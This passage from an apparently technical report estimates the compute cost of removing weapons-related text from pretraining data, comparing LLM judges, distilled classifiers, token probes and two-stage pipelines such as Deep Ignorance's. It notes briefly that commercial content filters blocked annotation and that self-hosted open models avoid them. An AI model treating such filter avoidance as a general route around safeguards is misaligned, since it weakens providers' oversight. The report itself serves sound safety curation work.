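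In one run, 3,936 of Nvidia's older A100 processors annotated about 500 million documents in roughly 3.5 hours:

3,936 × 3.5 ≈ 13,800 GPU-hours, or 28 per million documents.

The same model needs 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents on an H100. At 1,000 tokens per document, that costs $21,000 per trillion tokens, which is less than half the price of GPT-6 Luna but about 26 times that of the small neural classifier. The model writes a record of about 140 tokens for each document, covering all 18 properties, so a model that gave only a yes-or-no verdict should be faster.

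Idahl and colleagues report an overall agreement score of 0.779 with Gemini 3 Pro, where 1 would be perfect, and their model beat the much larger Gemini 3 Flash. The score is weak evidence of how well the model would filter hazards, because it averages over 17 properties, only one of which concerns harm, and that one is a general scale of inappropriate content. A group that wanted to detect documents containing weapons knowledge would have to write its own rubric and train its own model.

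*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes annotating a full pretraining corpus in about three days on eight H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. Google has used a variant of Sachdeva and colleagues' method to reduce low-quality text in the training data for its Gemma 3 models.

Sachdeva and colleagues calculate that judging documents for quality can save as much compute as it uses, but removing a small amount of hazardous text brings no such saving. In their tests, scoring a corpus with a mid-sized judge took 10 accelerator-hours, and training an 800-million-parameter model took 24. When trained on the better text the judge selected, the model reached the same quality with 44% less training, so scoring and training together took about 23.4 hours (0.56 × 24 + 10). Scoring with their largest judge took 49 hours, twice as long as the original training.

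### Anthropic's comparison of judges and smaller filters

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that tested a judge against cheaper filters and then trained models on the filtered text. Chen and colleagues were looking for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared these methods:

| Method | How it detects harmful text | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
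| Prompted judge | Applies a written definition of harmful content, in two versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Weighs words and word pairs | Word vectors |
| Named entities | Measures the density of listed names | String matching |

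Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of Anthropic's most capable models in 2024, and Haiku was a smaller, cheaper model in the same family. The holdout-loss method compares how well an ordinary model and a specialised model predict a document. The specialised model predicts weapons texts better, so a large difference between the two marks a document as harmful. Chen and colleagues produced the specialised model in two ways, by fine-tuning it on harmful documents and by putting such documents in its prompt.

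The researchers had no labelled documents to test the filters on, so they generated some. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version of Sonnet that does not refuse requests. On this test set, the prompted judge had the highest F1, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94.

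The test probably overstated Sonnet's performance, because Sonnet had written the documents it classified and answers to exam questions are much tidier than web pages. Even so, its lead was only 0.02, and Chen and colleagues considered it too expensive to run over the whole corpus. They used the small model for the full scan and tried two additions to it.

Adding the list of named entities, which flagged documents in parallel with the small model, brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents containing those names. Using the prompted judge as a second step made the filter worse. Filtering with the small model alone reduced the trained model's score on weapons questions, but with the judge added, the score was slightly higher than that of a model trained on unfiltered text.

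Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, so the judge's high F1 may not have carried over. The boundary of what counts as harmful may also be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. A second step can also hurt because a judge that reviews only flagged documents can return text to the corpus but cannot remove anything the first step missed, so each hazardous document it wrongly clears lowers recall. The slight rise above the unfiltered model may be noise, since removing text should not teach a model about weapons. The lack of a reduction is harder to attribute to noise and suggests that the judge cleared many of the documents that mattered.

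The result is for one model from 2024 and one set of instructions. A current model might do better, but a high score on synthetic documents would not be enough to show that.

Chen and colleagues therefore chose the small model alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered the trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

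(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

Filtering did not significantly lower accuracy on MMLU or worsen prediction of prose and code. It had a real but modest effect on WMDP, in a model that was weak in the subject even without filtering. Two-thirds of the model's above-chance score remained after filtering. The experiment doesn't show how much of that came from hazardous documents the filter missed and how much from ordinary science.

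### Flagged sets, audits and samples

Judges are affordable when they are run on a small part of the corpus. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, which would contain about 42 billion of the 500 billion tokens if they were of average length. Running GPT-6 Luna on them would cost $2,100, and a 70-billion-parameter judge would need about 2,900 GPU-hours, or $5,900. Given Anthropic's result, a group should test its judge on real documents labelled by specialists before using it to overrule the first filter.

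Auditing takes even less compute, and the judge's mistakes in an audit do not change the corpus. An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that a small safety classifier often overrated harm. The project ran the classifier over about 1.15 trillion tokens, then had samples of the flagged documents relabelled. Of 975 documents rated "severe", the highest level of harm, the relabelling confirmed the rating for 2.7% and found 61% to be harmless. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Of the sampled documents rated one level lower, 98% were less harmful than their original rating.

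Such an audit can use the most expensive model on the market. Reading 2,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each with GPT-6 Astra costs $10 at batch prices, and a cached 14,000-token rubric adds $14. But the audit measures only the filter's precision. Estimating how much the filter missed requires the judge to label a sample of the unflagged text as well.

Judges are most commonly used to label a sample for training a smaller model. Li and colleagues did this after calculating their $46 million bill. Because of the cost, *Co-LMLM* (2026), a project that marks facts in training text, had Gemini 3.1 Pro annotate a small set of documents and trained lightweight models to do the rest. Processing 500,000 medical documents with Qwen3-235B took 104.5 GPU-hours, which cost about $210. With GPT-6 Astra, 500,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2,500, not counting the tokens for instructions and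 answers.

Commercial judges have a further drawback for hazardous text. Idahl and colleagues found that commercial services' content filters sometimes blocked the annotation of problematic documents, and they had to label a small number by hand. Such documents are the examples most needed for a hazard classifier. Running an open model on a group's own processors avoids the company's filter, although the model itself may still refuse.

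## Small neural classifiers trained on a judge's labels

A group without the compute to run a judge over its whole corpus can have the judge label a sample, train a small model to reproduce the labels, and run that model over everything. Researchers call this distillation, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* has the most detailed measurements of the savings. Its student labelled documents about 50 times as fast as the teacher.

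### From a sample to a full scan

Distillation usually goes as follows.

1. The judge labels a sample of documents according to a written definition.
2. A program strips out any explanation and keeps only the label.
3. The developer trains the small model to predict the label from the document alone.
4. The developer tests the small model on labelled documents held back from training, and chooses a threshold.
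5. The small model scores every document in the corpus.

The definition appears only in step 1. Training fits the small model to the judge's decisions, so the scan needs no instructions. But changing the definition requires relabelling and retraining, whereas a judge needs only a new prompt.

Sample sizes vary widely. Rathi and Radford used 128,000 documents for their medical classifiers. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had a judge score 460,000 web pages for educational value. Essential AI labelled 104.6 million documents.

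Random sampling works well for common subjects but finds few examples of weapons knowledge. If 0.1% of web pages were hazardous, a random sample of 460,000 pages would contain only about 460 hazardous pages. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training on the hazard-proxy papers from WMDP and on pages that their blocklist had flagged. Hazardous text is far more common in such a training set than on the web, so the developer should choose the classifier's threshold using ordinary web text.

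The small model also learns the judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge marks every paper on vaccine production as hazardous, the small model will do the same. Random mistakes matter less because they partly cancel out over many examples.

### Encoders, generated labels, heads and probes

Many small classifiers are encoders, such as ModernBERT-large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned. An encoder turns each token into a vector that reflects the words before and after it. Generative language models read from left to right, so a token's vector reflects only what came earlier. This difference matters little when classifying a whole document, because the last token comes after all the others, but it matters more when labelling individual tokens.

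A small generative model can write its labels as text, as a large judge does. One answer can cover many properties of a document, and the developer can use the same software that runs large language models. But generating an answer is slow, and the answer may be malformed.

A classification head avoids both problems. It is a small final layer that turns the network's vector for a document into a score. It uses the same kind of formula as fastText, but the network's vector reflects word order and context. A head that produces a single hazard score has about a thousand weights, so nearly all the computation goes into producing the vector.

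The developer can train the whole network together with the head, or freeze the network and train only the head. A head trained on a frozen network is called a linear probe. It is quick to train because the network processes the labelled sample only once, and the developer then fits the head's weights to the saved vectors. A probe has few weights to adjust, so it is also less likely to pick up accidental patterns in noisy labels, which is why Rathi and Radford preferred it. However, it works only if the frozen network's vectors already separate hazardous text from harmless text.

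### Essential AI's choice of teacher

Essential AI wanted to give each of its 23.6 billion documents twelve labels for properties such as subject, page type and depth of reasoning. None of the labels concerns hazards, but scanning the same corpus for hazards would involve the same kind of work.

The developers first compared possible teachers by how well they agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of 2024. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa:

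κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The variant is lenient because each model could give up to two labels per category, and two models agreed if they shared at least one label.

| Teacher | Average kappa | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 104.6 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
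| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.54 | 53,800 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 46,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.74 | 1.40 | 20,800 |

The last column is the number of documents divided by the speed. Essential AI chose the 32-billion-parameter model, which was faster and more accurate than the 72-billion-parameter version. A 14-billion-parameter version reached a kappa of only about 0.52. DeepSeek-V3 produced the best labels, but the software available at the time ran it at 0.14 documents per second. At that speed, labelling the sample would have taken about 208,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as many as the eventual scan of the whole corpus.

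Six people labelled 1,150 documents in four of the categories to check whether models could serve as the reference. Each person agreed more with the large language models than with the other people. This supports using model labels for subjects and page types, but it doesn't show that a model would agree with a virologist about which papers are dangerous.

The student started as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general language model with half a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, its kappa on this task was 0.00. Essential AI trained it on 82 billion tokens of labelled documents to predict only the labels, not the documents' text.

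Much less training would have been enough. With 12 billion tokens, the student's kappa was 0.71 on randomly chosen documents and 0.74 on scientific and technical ones. With 82 billion it was 0.71 and 0.73. A training example averages 985 tokens (934 for the document and 51 for the labels), so:

- 12 × 10⁹ / 985 ≈ 12.2 million documents
- 12.2 × 10⁶ / (1.40 × 3,600) ≈ 2,400 GPU-hours of labelling

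That is about an eighth of the 20,800 GPU-hours needed to label the full sample. Essential AI actually used more than 20,800 GPU-hours for labelling because the developers added categories later and ran the teacher over the sample a second time. Essential AI did not test fewer than 12 billion tokens, so the minimum may be lower.

### The speed ladder

Essential AI measured how many documents a GPU could label per second as it changed the setup one step at a time. The last column applies each speed to the whole corpus:

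GPU-hours = 23.6 × 10⁹ / (documents per second × 3,600).

| Setup | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter teacher, full prompt and long answer | 1.40 | 4.7 million |
| Model reduced to 0.5 billion parameters | 5.07 | 1.3 million |
| Answer shortened from 791 tokens to 51 | 50.91 | 129,000 |
| Prompt removed (the setup used for the scan) | 70.28 | 93,000 |
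| Classification head instead of a written answer | 189.23 | 35,000 |

The calculation for the setup that Essential AI used agrees well with the actual run, in which 512 MI300X processors worked for about a week:

512 × 7 × 24 ≈ 86,000 GPU-hours, which Essential AI gives as about 90,000.

At $2 per GPU-hour, the scan would cost about $180,000. The teacher would have cost $9.4 million, and a classification head $70,000.

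Making the model 64 times smaller increased the speed only 3.6 times, because most of the time went into writing 791-token answers, and a small model still has to write one token after another. Essential AI then had a program convert the teacher's answers into short numerical codes and trained the student to write those, which increased the speed tenfold. The 32-billion-parameter teacher would also have been faster with no prompt and short answers. It could then process 6.30 documents per second, more than the small model managed with long answers.

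The small model's speed advantage therefore depends on the length of the answers. It was 3.6 times as fast as the teacher when both wrote long answers and 11 times as fast (70.28 / 6.30) when both wrote short ones. A group that switches to a small model but still has it write explanations gets little of the possible saving.

Removing the prompt made the scan 1.4 times as fast, even though the software was already caching the 2,104 tokens of instructions shared by every document. Cached results still take up memory, and the model has to compare each new token with them. Training without the prompt did no measurable harm to the labels. In a test of eight categories on random documents, the average kappa was 0.63 with no prompt and short answers, and 0.62 with the original format.

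The classification head is the fastest setup in the table, but Essential AI only timed it and did not use it for the scan. For a hazard filter that needs one score per document, it is the natural choice. It also gives the developer a vector for each document, which can be stored and used again. If each vector has 896 numbers of two bytes (an assumption based on the usual width of a model this size), the whole corpus needs

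23.6 × 10⁹ × 896 × 2 ≈ 42 terabytes.

A developer who later changed the definition of "hazardous" could avoid a second full scan by labelling a new sample, fitting a new probe and applying it to the stored vectors. This would work only if the vectors contained the information that the new definition depended on. A 10-gigabit connection can deliver the 42 terabytes of vectors in a little over nine hours, and applying the probe takes negligible compute.

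### What the student lost

On random documents, the student's average kappa was 0.71, against 0.74 for the teacher. On scientific and technical documents, it was 0.73 against 0.74. The averages conceal large changes in individual categories:

| Category | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Detailed subject | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Leftover web-page code and similar debris | 0.74 | 0.27 |
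| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |

These figures are for random documents. The student did better than its teacher at judging reasoning and correctness, possibly because it learned the teacher's usual answer and not its occasional errors. It did much worse at spotting debris and missing content.

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* points out that the drop in kappa from 0.74 to 0.27 exaggerates the change. Most documents have the same label in that category, so two annotators would agree over 70% of the time by chance. Observed agreement fell from 93% to 79%, but kappa fell much more because it corrects for chance agreement.

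Raw agreement is even less informative for a rare label such as "hazardous". Suppose 0.1% of documents are hazardous. A student that flagged nothing would agree with its teacher on 99.9% of documents and have a kappa of 0. A student with 70% recall and 70% precision would agree on 99.94% and have a kappa of about 0.70, but it would miss 30% of the hazardous documents. An average over twelve mostly common labels is therefore weak evidence of how well a student would filter hazardous documents.

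The results on mathematics are more relevant, because mathematics makes up only about half a percent of the corpus. The student found 97.6% of pages from known mathematics websites while selecting 0.52% of all documents. On a different sample, the teacher found 98.0% while selecting 0.50%. For web pages about code, the student found 97.1% and the teacher 96.5%. So a model with half a billion parameters can reliably find a rare subject. But recognising mathematics is easier than separating a paper on making a virus more transmissible from ordinary virology, and pages from websites devoted to mathematics are probably among the easiest examples.

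To save time, Essential AI also shortened any document longer than 30,000 characters before the student labeled it, keeping the first 10,000 characters, the last 10,000 and a random 10,000 from the middle. These excerpts are enough to identify the subject of a long document, but they omit 70% of a 100,000-character paper, and a laboratory protocol could easily be in the omitted text.

### FineWeb-Edu, a cheaper scan from 2024

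Penedo and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face had used distillation on a similar scale a year earlier to select educational pages from FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion a page met and justifying the total in up to 100 words.

The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the vectors from Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an encoder they kept frozen. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and tested it on the other 50,000. For the corpus, they kept pages with a score of at least 3. At that threshold, the F1 on the test pages was 82%, measured against Llama's scores as ground truth.

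Scanning the 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or 400 per trillion. Wang and colleagues gave the same figure for a neural classifier when they compared it with fastText. At $2 per GPU-hour, the scan would cost $12,000.

Labelling the sample added little compute. If each of the 460,000 pages had 1,000 tokens, reading them with a 70-billion-parameter judge would take 2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 460 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is 32 GPU-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, or about 240 at the speed of Essential AI's scan. Writing the justifications would add to this, but the total would still be a small part of the 6,000 GPU-hours.

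Essential AI's scan took more than nine times as many GPU-hours per trillion tokens as FineWeb-Edu's. Much of the difference comes from the size of the model. The weights file for Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* is 438 megabytes, which at four bytes per parameter means about 110 million parameters, less than a quarter of the number in Essential AI's model. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also produces its score in a single step. When Essential AI tried this with its own model, the model ran 2.7 times as fast. Together, these two differences could account for a factor of about 12, although the projects also used different processors.

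The FineWeb-Edu scan was cheap partly because the classifier probably read only the beginning of each page. The example code for Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* cuts off long texts, and the code for a similar model, NVIDIA's *FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier*, sets the limit at 512 tokens. If the same limit applied to the scan and every page had 1,000 tokens, the classifier read about half the corpus. Reading all of it would then have taken

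6,000 / 0.512 ≈ 11,700 GPU-hours, or 780 per trillion tokens.

Real pages vary in length, and long ones contain a large share of the text, so the classifier may have read less than half.

The opening usually shows whether a page is educational, but a hazard filter would need to check the rest too. With the same encoder, it could split each document into pieces of 512 tokens, score each piece and keep the highest score. This takes more compute and gives long documents more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another, it would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless documents with 20 pieces.

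### Rathi and Radford's token classifier

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove individual tokens and keep the harmless text around them, so they needed a label for every token. Because a judge can easily label a document but would be slow and awkward to use on each word, they took the labels from a language model's internal activity instead.

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the list as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few allowed to be active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as references to health. To produce their labels, Rathi and Radford used a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

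1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active, meaning four standard deviations or more above their average. Requiring two features reduced errors from features that were too general or badly described.
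3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. In "insert the catheter", for example, they wanted all three words to count as medical, not just the last.

The researchers applied this to 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers, and trained their classifiers on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. Labelling at this scale takes little compute. Even if the documents averaged 8,000 tokens, running Gemma over them would take about 9 GPU-hours at training speed. The method may be harder to apply to weapons, because an autoencoder for a small model may lack features for such a narrow subject. Labelling whole sentences or documents is an alternative that worked only slightly less well in the medical experiments.

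The classifier has to use context on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to biology or to computing. Rathi and Radford trained pairs of small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. For each token, they joined the vectors from the two models and fitted a linear probe to the result. They compared several networks, always with a probe on top:

| Network under the probe | Total parameters | Test F1 |
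|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two-direction pair, 61 million each | 122 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, with half its training text from medical papers | 122 million | 0.877 |
| Two-direction pair, 113 million each | 226 million | 0.885 |
| Two-direction pair, 224 million each | 448 million | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford call the last classifier a 224-million-parameter model, but that number counts only one direction. They describe the smallest pair as two models of 61 million parameters, "122M altogether", and the architecture they list for the 224-million size confirms that it is a single model. It has 14 layers with a width of 896, and its tokenizer has about 100,000 different tokens:

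- layers: 14 × 12 × 896² ≈ 135 million
- table of token vectors: 100,000 × 896 ≈ 90 million
- total: about 225 million for one direction

The final pair is therefore slightly larger than ModernBERT-large, and its F1 was 0.894 against ModernBERT-large's 0.812. The evidence that a smaller model outperformed ModernBERT-large comes from the smallest pair, which reached 0.880 with less than a third of the parameters. Nearly quadrupling the pair's size added only 0.014.

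The comparison also covers only frozen networks. Rathi and Radford note that learning by filling in hidden words, as models like ModernBERT do, can make a model's vectors less suitable for probes. Training all of ModernBERT-large's parameters on the task, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filter, might narrow the gap.

Both F1 scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain errors. The scores would also be lower for a rarer subject. Rathi and Radford's document classifier identified 18% of documents as medical, but hazardous text is probably a tiny fraction of the web.

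The same pair of models can also classify whole documents. With a new probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4's document labels, the pair reached a test F1 of 0.941. This is ordinary distillation from a judge, using a network the researchers had already trained.

### What the token classifier costs

Rathi and Radford describe the cost of running their classifiers only as "a small fraction of pretraining compute". The formula for scanning as a share of training, p / (3P), gives an estimate. For the final pair and their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, it is

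0.448 / (3 × 1.8) ≈ 8%.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scan would take about 2% as much compute as the training. For the smallest model in their experiments, with 61 million parameters, it would take about two and a half times as much compute as the training. The researchers could use one set of labels for all their models, so the smaller ones didn't need separate scans.

Running both models over a trillion tokens would take 2 × 0.448 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is about 450 GPU-hours at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training, or 3,400 at the speed of Essential AI's scan. The true count is up to 40% lower, because 180 million of the 448 million parameters are in token embedding tables, which are only used for lookups.

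A group that used this method would also have to train the pair. Rathi and Radford trained each model on four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, which for 224 million parameters is about 18 billion tokens:

2 × 6 × 224 × 10⁶ × 18 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 24 GPU-hours at training speed.

Even at a much lower speed, that adds little to a scan of a trillion tokens or more. But token scores take up more storage than document scores. At one byte per score, scores for a trillion tokens take up a terabyte, while scores for a billion documents take up a gigabyte.

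### Cost per trillion tokens

The table compares these scans with the 4-billion-parameter model from Idahl and colleagues, for which we assume 1,000 tokens per document. "Projected" means the developers measured the speed but did not scan a corpus that way. For Rathi and Radford, the GPU-hours are the estimates above, and the token count assumes 20 tokens per parameter for their largest model. The FineWeb-Edu figure counts all the text in the corpus, including the parts of long pages that the classifier probably skipped.

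| Method | Model size | Tokens scanned | Hardware | GPU-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential AI's teacher, long answers | 32 billion | Projected | MI300X | 195,000 |
| Idahl and colleagues, generated labels | 4 billion | Over 3 trillion | H100 | 10,300 |
| Essential AI's student, generated labels | 0.5 billion | 24 trillion | MI300X | 3,750 |
| Essential AI's student, classification head | 0.5 billion | Projected | MI300X | 1,400 |
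| Rathi and Radford, token probe on a two-direction pair | 0.45 billion | About 36 billion | H100 (assumed) | 450–3,400 |
| Penedo and colleagues, linear regression on a frozen encoder | 0.11 billion | 15 trillion | H100 | 400 |

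## Two-stage pipelines and the full cost of one published run

A two-stage pipeline runs a low-compute filter over the whole corpus and passes only the documents it flags to a filter that uses more compute. O'Brien and colleagues filtered 550 billion tokens with such a pipeline and published the FLOPs and the elapsed time. The filtering took more than twenty times as many GPU-hours as those FLOPs would need at the speed of the training run.

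### What two stages cost

Suppose the cheap filter costs c₁ per token, the costly one costs c₂, and the cheap filter escalates (passes on) a share e of the tokens. Scanning D tokens then costs

c₁D + c₂eD.

A first stage saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − e)c₂, the second-stage cost it avoids. The table applies the formula to costs from the previous sections, with the blocklist at $1 per trillion tokens.

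| First stage | Share escalated | Second stage | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Small neural classifier | $800 |
| fastText | 47.9% | Small neural classifier | $650 |
| Blocklist | 8.42% | Small neural classifier | $68 |
| None | 100% | 70-billion-parameter judge | $140,000 |
| Blocklist | 8.42% | 70-billion-parameter judge | $11,800 |

The fastText row uses the share of pages that Essential AI's simple mathematics filter had to select to reach 98.5% recall. That filter would save less than a fifth of the compute cost, because it sends so many pages to the second stage and also uses compute itself. The blocklist's share comes from the pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, and the table assumes that flagged documents have average length.

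The idea is older than language models. In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), Viola and Jones used a chain of 38 classifiers, called a cascade, to find faces in photographs. Nearly every region of a photograph contains no face, just as nearly every web page contains no weapons knowledge, so most of the work is rejecting easy cases quickly. In a smaller test, a cascade of ten classifiers that each checked 20 image features was about as accurate as a single classifier that checked 200, and nearly ten times as fast.

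### Recall through both stages

The pipeline removes a hazardous document only if both stages flag it. Its recall is therefore

R = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of hazardous documents that the first stage escalates, and r₂ is the share of those escalated documents that the second stage flags. Since r₂ can't exceed 1, R can't exceed r₁. If a blocklist catches 70% of the hazardous documents, even a perfect classifier behind it leaves 30% of them in the corpus.

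A developer has to measure r₂ on documents that passed the first stage. Two filters that each catch 90% of hazardous documents on their own could together catch anywhere from 80%, if they miss different documents, to 90%, if they miss the same ones. Losses also accumulate as stages are added. Viola and Jones calculate that ten stages with 99% recall each have a combined recall of about 90%.

What the second stage improves is precision. In a million documents, the blocklist would flag 84,200, and at the 11% precision estimated earlier, about 9,300 of those would be hazardous. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (both figures are assumptions):

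- hazardous documents removed: 9,300 × 0.95 ≈ 8,800
- harmless documents removed: 74,900 × 0.05 ≈ 3,700
- precision: 8,800 / 12,500 ≈ 70%

Running the classifier on the documents the blocklist flags raises precision from 11% to 70%. It lowers recall from 98%, the blocklist's figure on its test set, to about 93% (0.98 × 0.95). The classifier returns about 71,000 harmless documents and about 500 hazardous ones to the corpus.

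The first stage should therefore be loose. Viola and Jones set their first classifier to let through every face in their validation images, along with half of everything else. Loosening a blocklist so that it escalates another 1% of the corpus adds only $8 per trillion tokens if the second stage is a small neural classifier, but $1,400 if it is a 70-billion-parameter judge.

A developer who wants higher recall than the first stage allows can run both filters on every document and remove whatever either one flags, as Chen and colleagues did with their list of named entities. But this gives up the compute saved by running the second filter only on documents the first one flags.

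### The pipeline that O'Brien and colleagues ran

The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, works as follows.

1. The blocklist of 6,178 biology terms, whose construction an earlier section describes, checks every document. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the corpus without further review. These made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents and 90.64% of the annealing documents.
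2. A fine-tuned ModernBERT-large scores the rest, about 34.5 million pretraining documents and 8.3 million annealing documents.
3. The pipeline removes documents that score above 0.0105 and keeps the others.

*Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which has versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time, while many older encoders accept only 512. O'Brien and colleagues first tried two of these older encoders, BERT and SciBERT. ModernBERT performed better, which they attributed to its longer context window.

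They fine-tuned all of its parameters on 198,184 documents, going through them once:

| Type of document | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents from the WMDP collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Versions rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The training documents labeled harmless include WMDP's cybersecurity texts, so this classifier learned to let hacking material through. Filtering cyber content as well would require a second classifier, or at least different labels.

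Training the second-stage classifier on web pages that the blocklist flagged prepares it for the distinctions it will have to make, such as between a virology protocol and a news report about COVID-19. Viola and Jones similarly trained each stage on the mistakes of earlier stages. But this also makes the classifier dependent on its blocklist, because its training data includes few of the ordinary web pages that make up most of a corpus.

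The classifier processes documents longer than 8,192 tokens in chunks, and the whole document is removed if any chunk scores above the threshold. A 20,000-token paper has three chunks. An encoder limited to 512 tokens would need 40 for the same paper, and each chunk could produce a false alarm.

A threshold of 0.0105 looks extreme, but the score is not a reliable probability that a document is hazardous. It is more useful to look at how many flags the classifier upheld. In the annealing data, the blocklist escalated 9.36% of documents:

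- at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier upheld 2.02 / 9.36 ≈ 22% of the flags
- at 0.0105, it upheld 4.96 / 9.36 ≈ 53%

O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning because they wanted to avoid overfitting, and they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The lower threshold should certainly raise r₂, but we can't tell by how much from the share of documents removed.

Removing every flagged document would have left the annealing data with too little scientific text, so O'Brien and colleagues filled the gap with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the second-stage classifier had cleared.

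They tried several combinations of the two filters. In their main two-stage setup, the blocklist alone filtered the pretraining text, and the classifier reviewed only flagged annealing documents. In the setup that used the most compute, the classifier reviewed flagged documents from both the pretraining and annealing data. The models' average scores on hazardous biology knowledge were within about one percentage point of each other.

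### The FLOP account

For the most expensive setup, O'Brien and colleagues give these figures (the shares are calculated from them):

| Job | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling with Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Scanning flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Scanning flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
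| Stated total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | |

The rows add up to 2.61 × 10²⁰, and the small difference is presumably rounding. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, so filtering added

2.62 × 10²⁰ / 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%.

The setup in which the blocklist alone filters the pretraining text does without the largest scan and comes to 0.61%.

About 70% of the FLOPs went on preparation, meaning the first three rows. Preparation doesn't grow with the corpus, so its share shrinks as the corpus gets longer. The pretraining scan took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ / (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token of corpus, counting the tokens that the classifier never read. At that rate, preparation and scanning would take equal compute for a corpus of about 1.3 trillion tokens. For 15 trillion tokens:

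- preparation: 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs
- scanning: 1.4 × 10⁸ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs

Preparation would then be about 8% of the total. A group that already has a trained classifier can skip it altogether.

The largest row may be too high. The table attributes the synthetic documents to Llama 3.3 70B, as do O'Brien and colleagues in their project summary, but in the paper's description of the method, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the papers. If Llama 3.1 8B generated all the documents, the row should be 8/70 as large, or 1.5 × 10¹⁹, and the total would fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁰, or 0.46% of training.

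The scan rows are also about twice as large as expected. If flagged documents were of average length, the classifier read 8.42% of 500 billion tokens, or 42.1 billion. By the forward-pass rule, that takes

2 × 395 × 10⁶ × 42.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs,

against the 6.92 × 10¹⁹ in the table. One possible reason is that flagged documents are longer than average, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms. But the multiplier that O'Brien and colleagues used may explain it better. They measured 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token for training, and they describe the forward and backward passes as equally expensive. Half of 8.32 is 4.16, and

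4.16 × 395 × 10⁶ × 42.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.92 × 10¹⁹,

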